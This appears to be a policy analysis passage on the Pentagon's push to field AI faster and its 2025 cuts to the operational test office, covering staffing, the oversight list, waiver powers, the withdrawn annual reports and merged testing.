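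Security approval may take longer than any of this. In an August 2026 article for the online journal War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authorisation to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, so a program could miss the 30-day target even if it cut all its testing. Congress has allowed continuous authorisation and told the services to accept each other's approvals, but Kane and Chaudhry describe such acceptance as largely aspirational.

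The manual's risk-based approach suggests matching the amount of testing to the risk of each use. A model that drafts routine letters could enter service after only the tests that can be completed in a month. If a model proposes targets, the unit could keep using the previous version until the new one had completed operator trials and a field test.

### Is a newer model worth the risk?

Hegseth justifies speed by describing military AI as a race, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the AI office, has said that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". The strategy also favours learning in the field, where operators try a system and developers get their comments within days.

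When the new model is better, delaying its use leads to more errors. Suppose a unit produces 1,000 briefs a month, and the old model makes a serious error in 6 per cent of them. If the new model's error rate is 3 per cent, each month of further testing results in 30 additional errors. If its error rate is 9 per cent, fielding it would add 30 errors a month instead. On those figures, fielding it untested would result in fewer errors on average as long as the chance of its being worse was below one half.

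This reasoning works best for mistakes that are small, visible and reversible. A staff officer can correct a bad paragraph, and the unit can return to the old model. It works badly for a rare error that leads to an attack on the wrong building, because nobody can reverse the attack and a lower average error rate doesn't compensate for it.

Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption and welcome the removal of many barriers, but they object that the department lacks the staff, computers, data and test methods to absorb new models every few months. They argue that compressed testing defeats its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

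They also report that on 1 May the department increased the number of AI vendors authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its Claude model. If each vendor released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 a year, or one about every 11 days. If each test took 30 days, they would usually be testing two or three models at once.

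Some of the article's evidence is weaker than its main argument. Kane and Chaudhry state that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Defense One reported that Maven helped the military strike thousands of targets in the war's first days, which is consistent with that scale but doesn't confirm Claude's role.

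They cite a 2024 result in which Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The result is poor evidence about language models because it concerns image recognition, which the manual covers if the model is supervised. But it supports their complaint that the public has no recent independent figures for a system in heavy use.

Another of their figures comes from HalluLens, a benchmark for invented answers, on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so vendors may have replaced the models it tested. It also had models answer from memory, which is a different task from summarising supplied reports. Still, the rates vary so widely that a general reputation for accuracy can't replace a test on the unit's own work.

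According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's seven priority projects, which include agents for battle management. They add that the presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered standard testing methods, a plan for computing capacity and a reserve of outside technical experts. They consider these the right priorities, but the memorandum did not direct funding to assurance or name an office to lead it.

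## How independent are the testers after the cuts of 2025?

The Pentagon shrank its operational test office, which supervises its most realistic tests, before the push to field AI faster. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) allowed the office 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. It gave contracting officers seven days to end all contractor support and estimated the saving at more than $300 million a year.

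The armed services' own agencies still run the operational tests. The cuts mainly affect how closely anyone outside the services can check the agencies' test plans and results. They affect all three kinds of independence: technical (the checkers' own methods and understanding), managerial (their own choice of what to examine) and financial (a budget that the people under review don't control).

### How many people did the office lose?

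By GAO's count, the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, a cut of 76 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time of the memo. Military Times reported a smaller staff in May 2025, with 82 civilians and 12 military members. The memo allowed a staff of 45, which is 52 per cent below that total of 94. It is unclear why the counts of 106 and 82 civilians differ.

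The office later regained some posts. It had 45 civilian posts by September 2025, according to Military Times (2026), after several rounds of layoff notices. GAO's figures for each unit also add up to 45 in January 2026:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
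| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The column for May 2025 adds up to 89 posts instead of 126, and the missing 37 may have belonged to units that the office then abolished. The cyber unit has regained almost all of its former posts, but the land unit has only about a quarter of its own. The land unit would presumably review tests of an Army vehicle with AI sensors, such as the XM30.

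Salaries can account for only a small part of the stated $300 million saving. Even at $250,000 a year each, 96 posts would cost $24 million, or 8 per cent of the total. Most of the rest presumably came from contracts, so the loss of outside analysts may have mattered at least as much as the layoffs.

### What happened to the office's AI expertise?

The reorganisation abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times. The directorate probably included people who understood both AI and the 2024 manual, since AI would normally count as an emerging technology and the manual is a policy document. GAO's staffing table doesn't count AI specialists separately, so it doesn't show how many left or moved to another unit. The office's action officers, who each follow a set of programs, told GAO about gaps in expertise on electronic warfare,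 and some electronic warfare systems now use machine learning.

The office also lost outside help. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, analyses test results for the office and manages the department's raw test data. GAO found that stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Some of the institute's staff had experience with AI, including Jordan and Sparrow, who presented the developmental test office's AI guidebook.

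These losses weaken technical independence most. Suppose an action officer with ten years' experience with armoured vehicles reviews the test plan for the vehicle finder. According to the plan, no test image occurs in the training data. An AI specialist would ask whether both sets contain frames from the same flight. The officer doesn't work for the program but may not know to ask this, and so could rely on the program's account of its own data and approve a test that makes the model look better than it is.

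The office could borrow specialists from the developmental test office or the AI office. But both of those offices report to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes getting new technology into service.

### Why did the oversight list shrink?

The oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times, citing GAO, reports that programs came off the list because they had finished testing, because the department had cancelled or merged them, or because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

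Removing a cancelled program from the oversight list has no effect on the quality of testing. Removing a program because the office decides oversight is unnecessary is harder to judge, since an understaffed office has an extra reason to decide that. If the vehicle finder's program were removed on those grounds, the Director would no longer check its test plan.

Other counts of the list differ in what they include:

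- The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted programs marked for operational testing. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives 251 in May 2025 and 152 in August. GAO's higher total probably includes programs marked only for live fire testing.
- POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* has the same numbers but dates the change to 31 July, about a week earlier than the group's longer analysis.
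- Breaking Defense has 173 programs on the list in May 2025, before the removal of 90. This conflicts with GAO's table, where 173 is the number left afterwards.

The Army's XM7 rifle, which has a computerised sight, was one of the programs that lost operational test oversight. POGO points out that the test office's latest annual report had given the rifle and sight a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The office kept the rifle on the list for live fire testing.

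The shorter list doesn't make up for the smaller staff. There are now 3.8 programs for each authorised civilian post (173 programs and 45 posts), up from 2.1 before the cuts. GAO reports that action officers received more programs, programs outside their field, or both. Losing secure workspace also made it harder for them to oversee classified work.

The office's coverage is thinnest on the faster middle tier. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live fire testing. Their concern isn't evidence that any service has done so.

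### Can the Director still act alone?

Hegseth's memo also replaced the office's acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. O'Toole was only filling in, so the President didn't have to explain his removal to Congress. The office had no Senate-confirmed Director from January 2025 until Amy Henninger took over in March 2026. During that time it lacked much of the protection the law gives the post.

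The office also lost its senior executive deputies, who ranked roughly with two-star generals. Lower-ranking action officers took on the deputies' duties in addition to their own. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, GAO found that the senior deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). A civilian who has to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate now does so from a lower rank. The office plans to turn the deputies' jobs into senior supervisory posts below executive rank.

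Under the memo, the testing office could request contractors again after 60 days, but only with a review by the Deputy Secretary. The Deputy Secretary is also responsible for getting systems into service, and in March 2026 ordered that Maven become a formal program. If the review still applies, a Director who wants outside AI specialists to examine Maven needs clearance from the same official, which limits the office's managerial and financial independence.

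The office is still financially independent in the narrow sense that its budget doesn't come from the programs it reviews. But the Secretary, who wants those programs to move faster, was able to cut it by almost 80 per cent, according to Warren and Norcross. The two lawmakers say GAO's audit shows that the department isn't meeting its new legal duty to request enough money for the office. The provision they quote doesn't specify an amount, so the department can argue that a smaller budget is sufficient.

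Congress also ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due 60 days after the 2026 appropriations act became law. The department had not delivered it by May 2026. In June, the office was still analysing its workforce and workload.

### The AI office's new chain of command

The AI office used to report to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 the department had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering, who already supervised the developmental test office, according to GAO. This should make it easier for the two offices to align their guidance. But if people promoting an AI system disagree with people who want more testing, the under secretary can settle the dispute before it reaches the Deputy Secretary.

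The AI office leads the department's adoption of AI and also advises on how to test it, so it has never been an independent checker. Its Responsible AI Division had both jobs too. Officials told GAO that the division was meant to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers.

The division has very few people for either job. The department authorised ten posts in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026. Military Times reported that AI office officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. There are 378 reported uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division.

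Its working council, where different parts of the department discuss such problems, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that more collaboration might have eased. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets.

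ExecutiveGov reports that the department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing. Filling the posts would give programs more advice on monitoring and ethical principles, but that advice would not be independent because the division would still belong to the office that promotes AI.

### What can the Barrier Removal Board waive?

The January 2026 AI strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, with the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. On a plain reading, that power covers most of the rules written specifically for testing AI:

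| Requirement | Where it comes from | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational test of a major program | U.S. Code | No, but section 218 already exempts some programs |
| Live fire testing | U.S. Code | No, though the Secretary may waive the full test under the statute |
| The Director's access to records | U.S. Code | No |
| Model cards, data cards and a monitoring plan | 2024 manual | Probably |
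| Test data withheld from the developer | 2024 manual | Probably |
| Data poisoning and other attacks on the model | 2024 manual | Probably |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Possibly |

A major program with a vehicle finder might therefore keep the field test required by law but lose the withheld images, which give testers their best chance of catching rare faults.

The Secretary signed the strategy, so it would presumably override the Director's control over exceptions to the manual. It is unclear whether the board has waived any test requirement, or whether it must consult testers before doing so. If the board can waive a requirement over the Director's objection, officials who want a system fielded can decide what evidence the testers may collect.

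### Why did the Pentagon withdraw the annual reports?

On 30 July 2026, Henninger restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from her office. The department moved the reports to a secure site that requires a military access card. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

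The concern is plausible because software could compare hundreds of entries and find a weakness that several systems share, even if a report on one radar may reveal little. Withdrawing old reports gives little protection, because any capable intelligence service could have copied them years ago. POGO found that many of the old reports were still on the department's website on 17 August for anyone who knew the address, and has put copies online. The measure would protect future reports better.

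Warren and Norcross objected that the public needs the reports to judge whether expensive weapons are safe and effective. They asked the department to restore the reports and to answer a list of questions by 26 August. Warren pointed out that Henninger had promised at her confirmation hearing to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

POGO says the removal appears to violate federal law. Section 139 requires an unclassified annual report to Congress that needs no controls on its distribution. A separate law requires the department to post the reports it owes Congress on a public website. Sending Congress an unclassified report could satisfy the first law, but posting it on a site that requires an access card seems hard to reconcile with the second.

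After the withdrawal, the Director can still reach an unfavourable verdict and send it to Congress, but outside specialists can't check it. They could no longer learn from a public report whether an AI-enabled radar was tested adequately, or compare its record with those of earlier systems. The office needs this outside scrutiny more when it has less expertise of its own.

### Was the second check redundant?

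Hegseth's memo described some of the office's functions as redundant, and MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes the department's aim of removing "redundancy in the defense acquisition system". Hegseth also said the change would get troops what they need faster, according to DefenseScoop. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A unit that waits two more years for a better drone has to fight with the old one in the meantime, so delay can also lead to deaths.

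The Director's staff repeat the service agency's analysis because the first analysis may be wrong. Suppose the service's testers overlook one serious fault in five. If the Director's staff also overlook one in five, for unrelated reasons, 4 per cent of the faults get past both. If the staff are so overloaded that they overlook four in five, the share rises to 16 per cent. Cutting the second check to save money is therefore safest where the first is very reliable, but few services have long experience of testing machine learning.

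Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". POGO cites the M16 rifle, whose failures in combat in Vietnam after inadequate testing helped persuade Congress to create the office. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that it was "suspicious" to weaken the office before asking for a much larger defence budget. His suspicion about motive is hard to test. The lawmakers say that, as of May 2026, the department had given no justification for the reorganisation, which is easier to check.

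GAO's audit supports the critics on capacity but has not shown that any weapon reached troops with a fault the office missed. That is only weak support for the department, because development takes years and most programs that lost oversight in 2025 have probably not reached troops yet. GAO also worries mainly about faults that nobody documents.

### Can a merged test still produce an independent verdict?

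The department's most constructive argument is that testers can save time by merging their work. In its annual report, DOT&E proposed to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Evaluators would use data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's tests and early use by troops. GAO also wants testers involved earlier and testing in repeated cycles, so the dispute is more about who controls the evaluation's conclusions than about merging tests.

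Quade wrote in the report that the office had maintained its objectivity and independence, but this is the office's assessment of itself. A better test of independence is what the evaluators would control in a shared trial.

Suppose the contractor, the program office and the operational testers share 60 flights of the drone, and the crew misses the vehicle column on 15 of them, or 25 per cent. The contractor then argues that 10 flights shouldn't count because the camera was out of alignment. If the crew missed the column on nine of those 10, excluding them leaves six misses in 50 flights, or 12 per cent. Engineers who want to measure the model alone may be right to exclude the 10 flights. Operational testers should count them if cameras will also slip out of alignment in the field. To reach their own verdict, the testers need the raw data from all 60 flights and exclusion rules that everyone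 accepted beforehand.

Sharing every image with the contractor would also make the images unreliable as test data, because the contractor could train the next version of the model on them. The testers could share the images from 40 flights and withhold those from the other 20, which they would choose themselves to include snow and dusk. Version records would matter more, because merged testing encourages the contractor to update the model between flights.

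The legal limits on contractor staff restrict how far a major program can merge operational testing with its other tests. A flight on which the contractor's engineers adjust the model would not count as operational testing. Merging is easier on the alternative pathway, but there the Director can't require a plan that reserves some flights for the evaluators.

Early involvement can also affect the testers' judgement. If they advise the developer to fix the shadow problem with more desert images, they may later be slow to admit that the fix failed. A different team could write the final evaluation, but that takes more people, as does joining a program from the start instead of arriving for the final test.

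If the office filled all 45 civilian posts and assigned them only oversight work, each of the 173 programs would get about 1.3 working days of attention a week. Adding 15 military staff would raise that to 1.7. In that time, an officer could attend a program's meetings or go through its flight data, but would struggle to do both.
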